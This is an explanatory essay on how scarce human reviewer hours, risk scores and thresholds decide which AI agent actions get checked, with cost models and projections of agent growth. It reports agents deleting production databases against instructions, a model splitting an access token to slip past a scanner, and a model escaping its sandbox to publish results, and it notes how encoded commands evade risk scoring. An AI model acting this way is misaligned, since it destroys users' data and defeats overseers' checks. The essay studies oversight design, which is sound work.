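# How limited human review capacity decides which AI actions are checked

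## How an AI agent's action comes before a human reviewer

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out a task through tools such as a command line, a file system or an email account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans the next step, the surrounding software (the "harness") carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. An agent action is one step the agent takes in the world, such as running a command, sending a message or changing a file. The harness can also hold an action at a checkpoint until a person approves it.

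*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as all the ways in which people monitor, check, interrupt or override an automated system. Review is narrower and means that a person examines an action before or after it runs. If software examines the action, the term is automated review.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, notes in *Running auto mode in production* that agents now work for hours at a stretch, often several at once, and that reading every command then becomes the bottleneck. Some rule therefore has to select the few actions that a person sees.

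Letting the wrong action through can cause a lot of damage. In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, together with all the backups, and no person saw the command before it ran. The deletion took nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The developer had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), a credential did not match, so the agent looked for a fix and found an access token in an unrelated file.

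### From proposal to decision

Suppose a similar agent works at a company that does have a review process. A developer asks it to clear out old test data, and the model writes a command that deletes a table called "customers". The harness has received the command as text but has not executed it.

Human review depends on the harness holding the action until a reviewer has decided. Telling the agent to ask first is a much weaker safeguard. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025), drawing on the user's posts, put the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The instruction was only text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

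The next step is the risk score, a number that rules or a model assign to an action to estimate how likely or how serious harm is. Rules handle the easy cases. A typical rule in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a paper on a company system with 85 tools, raises the risk by one level for any operation on records that belong to a different brand. Twenty of the tools require approval. Claude Code's "auto mode" also starts with rules, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run unchecked, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier's decision is in effect a risk score with two values. Users can still write rules that forbid an action or require a prompt, and the harness applies those before the classifier runs.

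A table deletion is hard to score because the same command can be harmless on a test database and ruinous on a live one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 coding-agent actions, weighted heavily towards difficult cases like this. Some look alarming but do no damage, such as deleting a folder of packages that the developer can download again. Others hide a deletion inside encoded text. Turan's guard scored each action from 0 to 100, using rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. He also had three simulated reviewers label the same actions, using language models to play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance person. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but the result is believable. Whether an action is "too risky" depends partly on how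 much risk the judge accepts, so the score has no settled true value to estimate.

Scoring actions one at a time also misses their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rebuilt the token while the program was running. Each step could seem acceptable on its own, even though no one would have approved the outcome.

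Say the deletion of the customers table scores 62. If the company's threshold, the risk score above which an action goes to a person, is 50, the harness sends the deletion for review. Had it scored 40, it would have run at once. A false alarm is a harmless action sent for review, and a miss is a harmful action that never goes to review or that a reviewer approves. The two errors are rarely equally bad. In Turan's cost table, a false alarm counts as 1, letting through an action that needed approval counts as 5, and letting through one that somebody should have blocked counts as 50. He chose those numbers, and counting misses as less serious relative to false alarms would favour a higher threshold. Raising his threshold from 10 to 35 cut the proportion of harmless actions sent to the reviewer from 88% to 26%, but getting the guard's misses down to zero meant sending practically every harmless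 action as well.

Misses below the threshold can go unnoticed until the damage appears, whereas a person has to deal with every false alarm. The remedy is below-threshold testing, in which reviewers check a sample of items just under the threshold to learn how much harm it lets through.

The threshold's protection depends on how much expected harm the reviewed actions carry, so counting actions can mislead. Imagine a day with 1,000 agent actions. The table deletion has a 2% chance of hitting the live database, at a cost of $500,000, so its expected harm is $10,000. The other 999 actions together have an expected harm of $5,000. A company that reviews only the deletion checks 0.1% of its actions, but that one action carries two thirds of the total expected harm. This fraction, called the share of risk reviewed, matters for safety but is harder to know than the share of actions reviewed because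 it depends on the accuracy of the scores.

The deletion now waits in a queue. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for companies that run agents, the system registers the action as pending, notifies an approver and suspends the agent until an answer arrives. The backlog consists of actions or reports sent for review that nobody has yet examined. Whether it shrinks or grows depends on review capacity, the number of reviews of acceptable quality that the available people can complete in a given time. The definition includes quality because reviewers can clear a queue by rushing. Three reviewers who each spend five hours a day on reviews, at six minutes per review, can finish 150 a day. If 200 actions arrive every day, the backlog grows by 50 a day.

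Most systems cannot wait forever for a review, so they need a time-out default for items that nobody reviews in the allowed time. The system may allow, block or close the item. Claude Code faces an extreme case when it runs in the background with no user present. It normally stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, but in the background it ends the process instead. If a company chose "allow" as the default for its table deletions, a harmful deletion that nobody reviewed in time would be delayed but would still happen.

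If a reviewer does reach the deletion in time, they have to find out which database the connection points to, whether a working backup exists, and whether "clear out old test data" covered this table. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing down in advance what a reviewer must establish before accepting, and getting the reviewer's own judgment before revealing what the agent recommends. Getting that judgment first guards against the reviewer simply agreeing with the agent. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If not, the harness can return the refusal to the model as the result of the attempted step, and the agent can look for a safer route, perhaps by asking which tables the developer meant.

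### Before the action or after it

The review described so far happens before an action runs, so a refusal prevents the harm. But it also delays every action in the queue, including the harmless ones, and an agent that stops every few minutes for permission is much less useful.

Reviewing an action afterwards doesn't delay the agent. The harness keeps a record, and someone examines it an hour or a week later, when they can only repair the damage or make a repeat less likely. How well this works depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, partly because a developer can inspect the edits later through version control, which keeps the earlier states of the files. At PocketOS, the backups were lost along with the database, so a reviewer who opened the log even ten seconds later would have been too late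 to prevent the loss.

Reversing an AI agent's action quickly may not undo all its effects. An internal OpenAI model was told to post some results only to the company's chat system. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public code site. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants in the same benchmark contest had already seen the method and later used it.

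Review after an action can be a good way to change what happens next. The prospect of an audit may deter a human employee, but changing a model's behaviour depends mostly on its operators, who can withdraw access, retrain it or write a new rule. OpenAI paused the model, turned the recorded failures into tests and restored limited access only after adding safeguards. One of those safeguards is an automated monitor that follows the whole run. When it detects signs that the model is getting round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, whose review then comes after the earlier steps but before the remaining ones.

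### Who the reviewer is

Three kinds of people may review an agent's action. For most coding agents, the reviewer has been the user, who gets a permission prompt, which is a request from the agent to approve an action before it runs. The user knows better than anyone what the task was, but also wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues criticize current designs largely because the same person pursues a goal through the agent and has to judge the safety of each step. As prompts accumulate, users become less attentive and end up approving nearly all of them. Review capacity here depends on how much patience the user has left, and no manager schedules it.

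Since August 2026, software has taken over much of that work in Claude Code. New sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans now run in auto mode by default and return to manual approval when the agent is repeatedly blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include deleting a live table.

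A company that deploys agents may instead give the queue to its operations staff, who have no stake in finishing the task and can work in shifts and specialise. They lack the user's context, so each review takes longer. The company also has to plan for the volume of reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* asks deployers to name the person or role responsible for each decision, and to convert a threshold's percentages into the number of cases people will have to review. For example, if agents take 50,000 actions a day, a threshold that flags 2% of them produces 1,000 reviews a day.

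The safety or security team of an AI lab watches agents that the lab's own employees use, and in some cases customers' sessions. It is often checking whether the model is evading controls or acting against instructions, so a single table deletion matters to it mainly as evidence about the model. Much automated review happens before a person is involved. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has four automated layers ahead of the human response: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Anthropic has used a model to grade sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, on a severity scale where deleting rows from a production database rates 7 out of 10. People on these teams mostly review actions after they have happened, and they see only what the software passes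 on to them.

### Two ways to choose the threshold

Operations staff and lab teams have a fixed number of hours, and somebody has to choose the threshold that fills them. A risk-set threshold is one fixed by the expected harm of leaving an action unreviewed, whatever the number of actions above it. A capacity-set threshold moves up or down so that the number of actions above it matches review capacity. Under a capacity-set threshold, the fate of the customers table can depend on the day of the week:

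- Quiet day, threshold 50: the deletion scores 62, and a reviewer examines it.
- Busy day, threshold 70: the deletion scores 62, and it runs unexamined.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows how reviewers can check less without being careless. It models reviewers who weigh each check against the delay it imposes on the rest of the queue, and their best policy is to check less when the queue is congested. In one calculation, risky work becomes more common, which increases the reviewers' load and raises the error probability that triggers a check from about 11% to about 33%. Work with a 20% chance of error would be checked before this change but not after it. The result is theoretical and doesn't draw on workplace observations, though its direction is hard to dispute.

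A risk-set threshold would stay at 50 on both days. On the busy day the deletion would join a longer queue, and if no reviewer reached it in time, the time-out default would determine whether it went ahead. A risk-set threshold therefore ensures review only if there are enough reviewer hours, but managers can at least see the shortage by counting the backlog. With a capacity-set threshold, reviewers finish their work on both days, and unless someone has recorded the move from 50 to 70, the busy day's figures look as good as the quiet day's.

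## Setting the threshold by expected harm or by reviewer hours

The thresholds of 50 and 70 in the last example were arbitrary. To choose one by expected harm, a company has to work out what a review is worth. That takes four quantities: the probability p that the action is harmful, the loss L if it is, the chance d that a reviewer catches the harm, and the cost c of the review. If nobody examines the action, the expected loss is p × L. If somebody does, the company pays c and the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − d), since reviewers miss some harmful actions. A review is therefore worth its cost when

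p × L × d > c.

If L, d and c are the same for every action, the threshold set by risk is the probability c / (L × d). A risk score from 0 to 100 can replace p once someone has matched each score to a probability.

If one bad action by a company's agents can do $10,000 of damage, reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, and each review costs $4 (about six minutes of a person paid $40 an hour), the threshold is 4 / (10,000 × 0.8) = 0.0005, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm. At that threshold, reviewers examine an average of 2,000 actions, at a cost of $8,000, for each harmful one they see. Because they catch 80% of the harmful actions, those reviews save $8,000 on average, which equals their cost. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything and still be worth employing, provided they still catch 80% of harmful actions when they see them so rarely.

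In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version of this rule for an agent that must either act or ask a person, assuming the person is always right (d = 1). To minimise expected cost, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of error exceeds the labour cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. The theorem has no term for the number of people available to answer.

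They also measured the thresholds that eight language models apply when nobody sets one. The models made decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations, with a note on how accurate their prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when its expected accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. By the formula, the first treated an error as about twice as bad as an escalation, and the second treated it as eleven times as bad. These are small models from 2025, and the problem was easy to fix with training. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation, another small model made the right choice in every test but one. But when the researchers removed the accuracy note, that model made up an accuracy figure and was right only about 84% of the time. Getting a good estimate of p is much harder than weighing errors against escalations.

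### Filling the available hours

A capacity-set threshold starts from the staff. Let N be the number of actions a day, H the reviewer hours available and m the hours one review takes, so that review capacity is H / m. The threshold is the probability t at which

N × (share of actions with p above t) = H / m.

This equation doesn't include the size of the loss, L, so a company could move its agents from a test system to the live one, raising L a hundredfold, and get the same threshold. Some banks have set their alert numbers in roughly this way.

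Suppose the company's agents take 20,000 actions a day and 3% of them have a p above 0.0005. The 3% is illustrative, though *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of mixed teams, cites telemetry in which agents escalated between 1% and 3% of the time. If the threshold is set by risk, 600 actions a day need review, but the company has 40 reviewer hours a day, enough for 400. If activity grows to 80,000 actions a day with the same mix, 2,400 need review, which would take 240 hours, but the staff can still review only 400.

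A manager could also fit the reviews into the available hours by shortening them. All 2,400 fit into 40 hours if each takes one minute, but d is then unknown. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have very serious consequences, says that the number of outputs times the time a proper review needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. It cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Because c and d are linked, a company that cuts one should measure the other again.

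### The price of a declined review

If 2,400 actions are worth reviewing but reviewers can check only 400, a threshold set by capacity rises until only 400 actions lie above it. How far it rises depends on how the probabilities are distributed. Suppose it reaches 0.004. The company then skips reviews of actions just below the threshold, even though each review would cost $4 and prevent about 0.004 × $10,000 × 0.8 = $32 of expected harm.

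It leaves 2,000 such reviews undone every day, each of which would prevent $4 to $32 of expected harm. Doing them all would cost $8,000 a day and prevent $8,000 to $64,000 of expected harm.

The $32 is the implied price of a review, the value a review must reach before the company will carry it out. The company may never have chosen or known this figure, but anyone can calculate it from the current threshold. An economist would subtract the $4 and call the remaining $28 the shadow price of capacity, meaning the net gain from one more review.

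*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best assignment policy can account for limited capacity with such a price alone. The agents are people or models that make predictions, and each can take only a fixed share of the tasks. The policy estimates how well each agent would do on a task, subtracts a price for that agent's capacity and picks the agent with the highest result. Nobody has to know the distribution of tasks in advance, because a running tally can estimate the price. If reviewers should take 0.5% of actions (400 of 80,000), each action sent to them raises the tally by 0.995 and every other action lowers it by 0.005. Sending them more than 0.5% of actions in an hour therefore raises the tally, and with it the threshold for the next review.

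Tests of the method used medical images, bank marketing records, exam questions and noisy photographs, and the photograph test included a human annotator as one of the agents. The method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same workloads. The tests were easier than agent oversight would be, because the system learned immediately whether each prediction was right.

A real queue gives a similar signal, and this is the best argument for letting the threshold move. Each review delays the rest of the queue, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, so its true cost is more than $4. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The model should pass a question on when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the extra future cost of a longer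 queue.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reach a similar rule for social media posts. A post goes to reviewers only if the weighted loss that a review would avoid is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. They simulated a platform whose staffing repeatedly dropped from nine reviewers to two and then recovered. The rule stayed close to the benchmark, while policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of arriving posts and available reviewers.

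A careful calculation of harm would therefore recommend some of the changes in a threshold set by review capacity. If a review imposes $6 of delay on the rest of the queue, the company should decline reviews worth less than $10. But both of these queue-based rules take the number of reviewers as given. They are suited to managing an occasional shortage of reviewers, and the answer changes if the shortage is constant.

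### Whether this is just triage

A manager might reply that this is ordinary triage. Hospitals see the sickest patients first because doctors are scarce, and few people call that negligent. The manager would say that if the company can review only 400 actions, it should review the 400 where review prevents the most harm, and that a threshold set by capacity selects those actions.

The triage argument justifies ranking the actions, though the ranking should use p × L × d rather than p alone, and should divide that value by review time if some reviews take longer than others. The top 400 actions are the same whichever way the company sets its threshold. But triage doesn't justify stopping at 400 reviews when 2,400 are worth doing. Under triage, the only reason to stop there is that last year's hiring doesn't allow for more.

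In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study public programmes that screen people for help, such as jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. They treat whom to screen and how many to screen as separate questions. For any fixed capacity, the best policy is to rank people by risk and screen from the top. To decide how large the capacity should be, they compare the benefits and costs of screening more people with those of improving prediction.

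Their data cover 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, and the model explained only 15% of the variation in length of unemployment. An office that screened 10% of people would have found 28% of the long-term cases. It would have had to screen about 40% to find three quarters of them. In their theoretical model, too, a small increase in capacity usually helped more than an equally small improvement in prediction.

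That last result doesn't directly apply to a company that is buying a better scoring model when it could be hiring reviewers. It assumes that the group at risk is at least 3% of the population and that capacity is no larger than the group. Harmful agent actions are much rarer than that, and the company in the example almost certainly reviews more actions than are harmful. The company can still use the same method of comparison, and the implied price supplies one side of it.

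If the price stays at $32 for weeks, the company can hire. A reviewer who does 50 reviews a day costs $200, and at that price the first extra reviewer prevents almost $1,600 of expected harm a day. Each further reviewer prevents less, and hiring is worthwhile until the price falls to $4, the cost of one review. The company may have good reasons to stop earlier, perhaps because qualified people are hard to find, but it would then have to argue that the next hour of review costs $320 (ten reviews at $32) and not $40. Used this way, a capacity-set threshold is a form of triage until staffing catches up. If nobody calculates the price, or nobody with a hiring budget sees it, the threshold keeps rising.

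Reid and colleagues propose that the company set a limit on the review load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the company has to slow the agents, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers; the proposal doesn't list raising the threshold as an option.

A better objection than triage is that the $32 may be wrong. It depends on an estimate that p is 0.004, and few scoring systems can distinguish 0.004 from 0.0005. If the true figure is 0.0005, each declined review was worth only the $4 it would have cost, so the company has lost nothing. Below-threshold testing can help show which figure is closer. Among 1,000 actions just under the line, reviewers should find about three harmful ones if p is 0.004, and probably none if it is 0.0005. The test would cost $4,000 and occupy the whole staff for two and a half days, but the company may be losing more than $4,000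 in a single day.

The same uncertainty makes the published figures from AI labs hard to judge. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs go to further review. Such small shares could be right if the filters are good and the fifty-first transcript is almost certainly harmless. An outsider would need to estimate the value of reviewing that next transcript to tell whether expected harm or staffing set the number.

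### Quotas, guaranteed reviews and random samples

Few organisations use one threshold for everything. A common alternative is a fixed quota for each category, such as 200 reviews a day for database changes and 200 for outgoing email. Each category then has its own threshold and its own implied price. If the price is $32 for databases and $6 for email, moving one review from email to databases prevents another $26 of expected harm. Quotas can still make sense, because scores from different models may not be comparable and one noisy category could otherwise take up the whole day's reviews. Comparing the prices periodically would show whether the split is still sensible.

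Another variant guarantees review for some actions, whatever their score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which an agent escalates an action if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if it is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend on its own. A platform can also guarantee review for listed users, as Meta has done for prominent accounts. The formula justifies the guarantee for irreversible actions because L is large and often hard to estimate. It justifies the guarantee for a listed user only if mistakes about that user do more harm than mistakes about others.

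Guaranteed reviews also use the same reviewer hours. If 300 of the company's 400 daily reviews go to irreversible actions, only 100 are left for all other actions, so the threshold for those is higher. At 80,000 actions a day, 1,200 would be irreversible, three times what the staff can review, and the company would need a threshold for irreversible actions too.

Random samples are useful mainly for what the company learns from them, since reviewing an average action prevents far less than $4 of harm. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system's estimates for some type of case can become too optimistic, so that it stops sending those cases to experts and no longer gets the feedback that would correct the estimates.

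Lykouris and Weng produced an extreme case of this in a simulation. A standard learning rule sent reviewers none of the roughly 38,000 posts of one type, though 95% of them were harmful, because another type of post always took priority, and its estimate of the harm stayed at zero. Their remedy was to reserve a place at the front of the queue for one post at a time of a type the system was still unsure about. This takes less reviewer time than random sampling but, unlike random sampling, works only for types of harm that the system already knows it is unsure about.

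### Matching cases to reviewers

So far d has been the same for every reviewer and action. In practice one person may be good at spotting a dangerous database command and poor at judging a payment, so a company can use the same hours better by choosing who reviews which actions. Research on "learning to defer", which trains systems to decide when a person should take over from a model, long left out the limit on how many cases the best reviewer can take.

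*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that accounts for analysts' limited capacity when assigning cases. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly, and it can learn this from records in which only one analyst saw each case, which is what most companies have. A solver then assigns a whole batch, such as a day's cases, to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's limit.

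They tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model picked out the suspicious applications, and the system divided these between the classifier and nine simulated analysts. Across six combinations of alert rate and error cost, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of the six, it did significantly better than an earlier method that passes a case to the next-best analyst when the best one has no capacity left.

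In the sixth setting, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. The alert rate there was low, and a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm. This is a bad sign for using the method on agents, where the costs are often just as lopsided; Turan's table had a ratio of 50 to 1 for the worst actions. DeCCaF did come out ahead with the same costs and a higher alert rate, but the 8.4% may not carry over. The researchers also simulated the analysts and designed their error patterns.

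*FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) describes a companion dataset with 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios for methods of this kind. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports that Nguyen and colleagues later put workload limits into the training of the assignment model itself. Turan suggests a policy that escalates agent actions based on the expected benefit of a review, given how much of the reviewer's attention is left, but he has not built one.

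All of this work takes capacity as an input. In DeCCaF, capacity is a table of how many cases each analyst can handle in each batch, and the alert rate, which determines how many cases reach the analysts, is fixed before cases are assigned. Better matching can't make up for a wrong stopping point, and it slightly widens the gap between the number of actions worth reviewing and the number the company can review. If better matching raised d from 0.8 to 0.9, the probability at which an action becomes worth reviewing would fall from 0.0005 to about 0.00044. The company would then have more than 2,400 actions worth reviewing each day and still have capacity for only 400.

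## What growth in agent activity does to the share of risk reviewed

The company's jump from 20,000 to 80,000 actions a day was hypothetical, but growth on that scale is realistic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates from chip sales and an index of how well chips run models that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate in its *Data Insights* in November 2026, puts the growth in raw computing capacity at only 2.6-fold.

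Chip capacity sets only an upper limit on what agents do, since chips can stand idle. Figures on actual use are less complete, but several show faster growth. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and the share of individual users who requested at least one task worth over eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold. The number of actions has therefore probably grown faster than the number of users. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) gives a later count of requests. Business users sent three times as many to large reasoning models as they had seven months earlier, though a single request can lead to one action or to hundreds.

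Growth is fastest inside the labs. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the researchers' use by what it would cost outside customers. Monthly doubling can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the heaviest 1% of the company's daily users were each running more than 60 hours of agent work a day. A person would need seven and a half working days to watch one such day in real time.

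Agents are also writing more code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a viral misreading of that figure. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

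These figures count users, hours, requests, money and code, but a review queue is made up of actions. Better figures may come. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of agents' actions among three things the public should be able to track. For now, capacity is a reasonable guide to growth in actions. If actions grow 4.6 times a year, they increase tenfold in about 18 months.

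Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run enough top-tier agents to match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Even if they all did nothing but review, each would have to cover 1.4 to 7 hours of agent work for every hour on the job. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be demand for that many agents.

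### Ten times the actions, the same 1,000 reviews

A larger company's agents might perform 100,000 actions a day while its staff can complete 1,000 reviews. If the agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day eighteen months later and review capacity has not changed, the share of actions reviewed falls from 1% to 0.1%. The share of risk reviewed falls by less, because reviewers take the riskiest actions first. How much less depends on how unevenly the risk is spread.

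The calculation that follows is illustrative. It assumes that the expected harm of actions follows a Pareto distribution, a common description of quantities such as wealth, where a few cases hold much of the total. The fraction of actions with expected harm above x is then

(m / x)^α,

where m is the smallest expected harm and α, which must be greater than 1, sets how concentrated the risk is. A lower α means more concentration. If reviewers examine the top fraction q, the threshold is the x at which this expression equals q, which is m × q^(−1/α). In a Pareto distribution the average above any threshold is α / (α − 1) times that threshold, and the average over all actions is α / (α − 1) times m. Actions above the threshold are therefore q^(−1/α) times as risky as the average action. As they make up a fraction q of all actions, their share of the total risk is

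q × q^(−1/α) = q^(1 − 1/α).

The top 20% of actions carry 80% of the risk at α = 1.16 (the 80/20 rule) and 45% at α = 2. Either value could be wrong for real agents. The imaginary day on which one table deletion out of 1,000 actions carried two thirds of the expected harm would need an α of about 1.06. The results below assume that the average action has an expected harm of $1 and that the scores rank every action correctly.

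| Concentration of risk | Actions a day | Share of risk reviewed | Unreviewed expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.16 | 100,000 | 53% | $47,000 |
| α = 1.16 | 1,000,000 | 39% | $614,000 |
| α = 2 | 100,000 | 10% | $90,000 |
| α = 2 | 1,000,000 | 3.2% | $968,000 |

Volume has grown tenfold, but unreviewed harm has grown about 13-fold in the concentrated case and 11-fold in the other. Most of that growth comes from volume. If the company had kept its threshold and hired enough people for 10,000 reviews a day, the share of risk reviewed would have stayed at 53% in the concentrated case and 10% in the other, but unreviewed harm would still have risen tenfold. With capacity kept at 1,000 reviews a day, unreviewed harm is 31% higher than it would have been with the extra staff in the concentrated case, and 8% higher in the other. The exact value of α matters little here, because unreviewed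 harm grows between 10-fold and 15-fold for any α above 1.

The extra harm is still worth preventing. At $4 a review, the 9,000 additional reviews would cost $36,000 a day. If reviewers catch 80% of the harm they see, those reviews would prevent about $115,000 of expected harm a day in the concentrated case (α = 1.16) and $55,000 in the other (α = 2). The shortage also raises the implied price of a review, from about $6 to $43 in the concentrated case and from $4 to $13 in the other.

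Hiring can't hold unreviewed harm at its old level, though. To get back to $47,000 a day in the concentrated case, reviewers would have to examine about 705,000 of the million actions, because much of the remaining harm is spread across a huge number of small risks. Few of those reviews would be worth $4. With a threshold set by risk, the number of reviews grows in proportion to volume, but the total harm from unreviewed actions still grows.

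### When the score is noisy

No real score ranks every action correctly. One way to model the error is to multiply each action's true expected harm by a random factor, with no bias towards over- or underestimating, and rank the actions by the result. Suppose about two thirds of the scores are within a factor of three of the truth. In the concentrated case, the share of risk reviewed is 48% at 100,000 actions and 35% at a million, only a little lower than with perfect scores. The biggest risks are so far above the rest that an error of this size rarely drops them out of the top 1,000.

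At α = 2, the same noise nearly halves the share, to 5.7% and then 1.7%. If two thirds of the scores are only within a factor of ten of the true risk, the share drops to 36% and then 25% in the concentrated case, and to 2.6% and then 0.5% at α = 2. Errors that large are plausible, because few scoring systems can tell a 0.004 chance of harm from a 0.0005 chance, a factor of eight.

Noise makes unreviewed harm grow by a smaller factor. With the factor-of-ten error at α = 1.16, unreviewed harm rises just under 12-fold instead of 13-fold. The company is no better off, because it was reviewing less of the risk to begin with and so had less coverage to lose.

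Random error is also the least damaging kind. A harmful action can score low because of what makes it harmful, as when an agent hides a deletion in encoded text or splits an access token to get past a scanner. If half of all expected harm came from actions that the score rated as routine, the best possible ranking of the others would cover about 26% of the risk at 100,000 actions and 19% at a million. Additional reviewers working down from the top of the list would reach the actions rated as routine very slowly.

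### Why the hit rate improves

A review team is likely to track its hit rate, the share of reviewed actions that prove harmful, because the figure is easy to collect and a low one suggests that reviewers are wasting time on false alarms. When the volume of agent actions grows and the threshold for review rises to match capacity, the hit rate goes up.

This example uses the α = 2 case with accurate scores and assumes that every harmful action costs $1,000, so an average expected harm of $1 means that one action in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers again catch 80% of the harmful actions they see.

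| Each day | 100,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions among the 1,000 reviewed | 10 | 32 |
| Harmful actions caught | 8 | 25 |
| Hit rate | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Misses | 92 | 975 |

The same staff, doing the same number of reviews, catch three times as many harmful actions, and false alarms per catch have fallen from 124 to about 39. Everything the team can count from its own work has improved, but misses have risen from 92 a day to 975. Reviewers would see almost none of those misses, because all but about six are actions that never reached them.

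If the company hired enough people to do 10,000 reviews a day at the higher volume, the hit rate would drop from 2.5% back to 0.8%, even though misses would fall from 975 to 920. A manager judged by the hit rate therefore has a reason not to ask for more staff.

A hit rate can also rise because the scoring has improved. Reviewers can distinguish this from the effect of a higher threshold by testing a sample of actions that scored just below the threshold. The sample should contain fewer harmful actions if the scoring has improved, because more of them now score above the threshold, and more if the threshold has risen. In this example, the chance of harm just below the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.6%, so reviewers who tested 1,000 such actions would catch about 4 harmful ones at the lower volume and 13 at the higher. The test would take a full day's review capacity, so it is tempting to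 skip when the queue is longest.

### Whether ten times the actions means ten times the harm

The calculation assumes that new actions are as risky as the old ones, but agents might become safer. If every action became half as risky, the dollar figures would halve, but the shares would stay the same because they depend only on how risk is distributed. For harm from unreviewed actions to stay constant while volume rose tenfold, the average action would have to become 13 times safer in the concentrated case and 11 times safer in the other.

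Agents could make fewer ordinary mistakes per action, since models are improving quickly. OpenAI found that its researchers' agents generally succeeded more often between January and July 2026, though people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But success at a task is only loosely related to safety, and a capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. People are also giving agents longer tasks, often with wider access. The chance of harm per action could fall while the loss from each harmful action rises, so expected harm might not fall.

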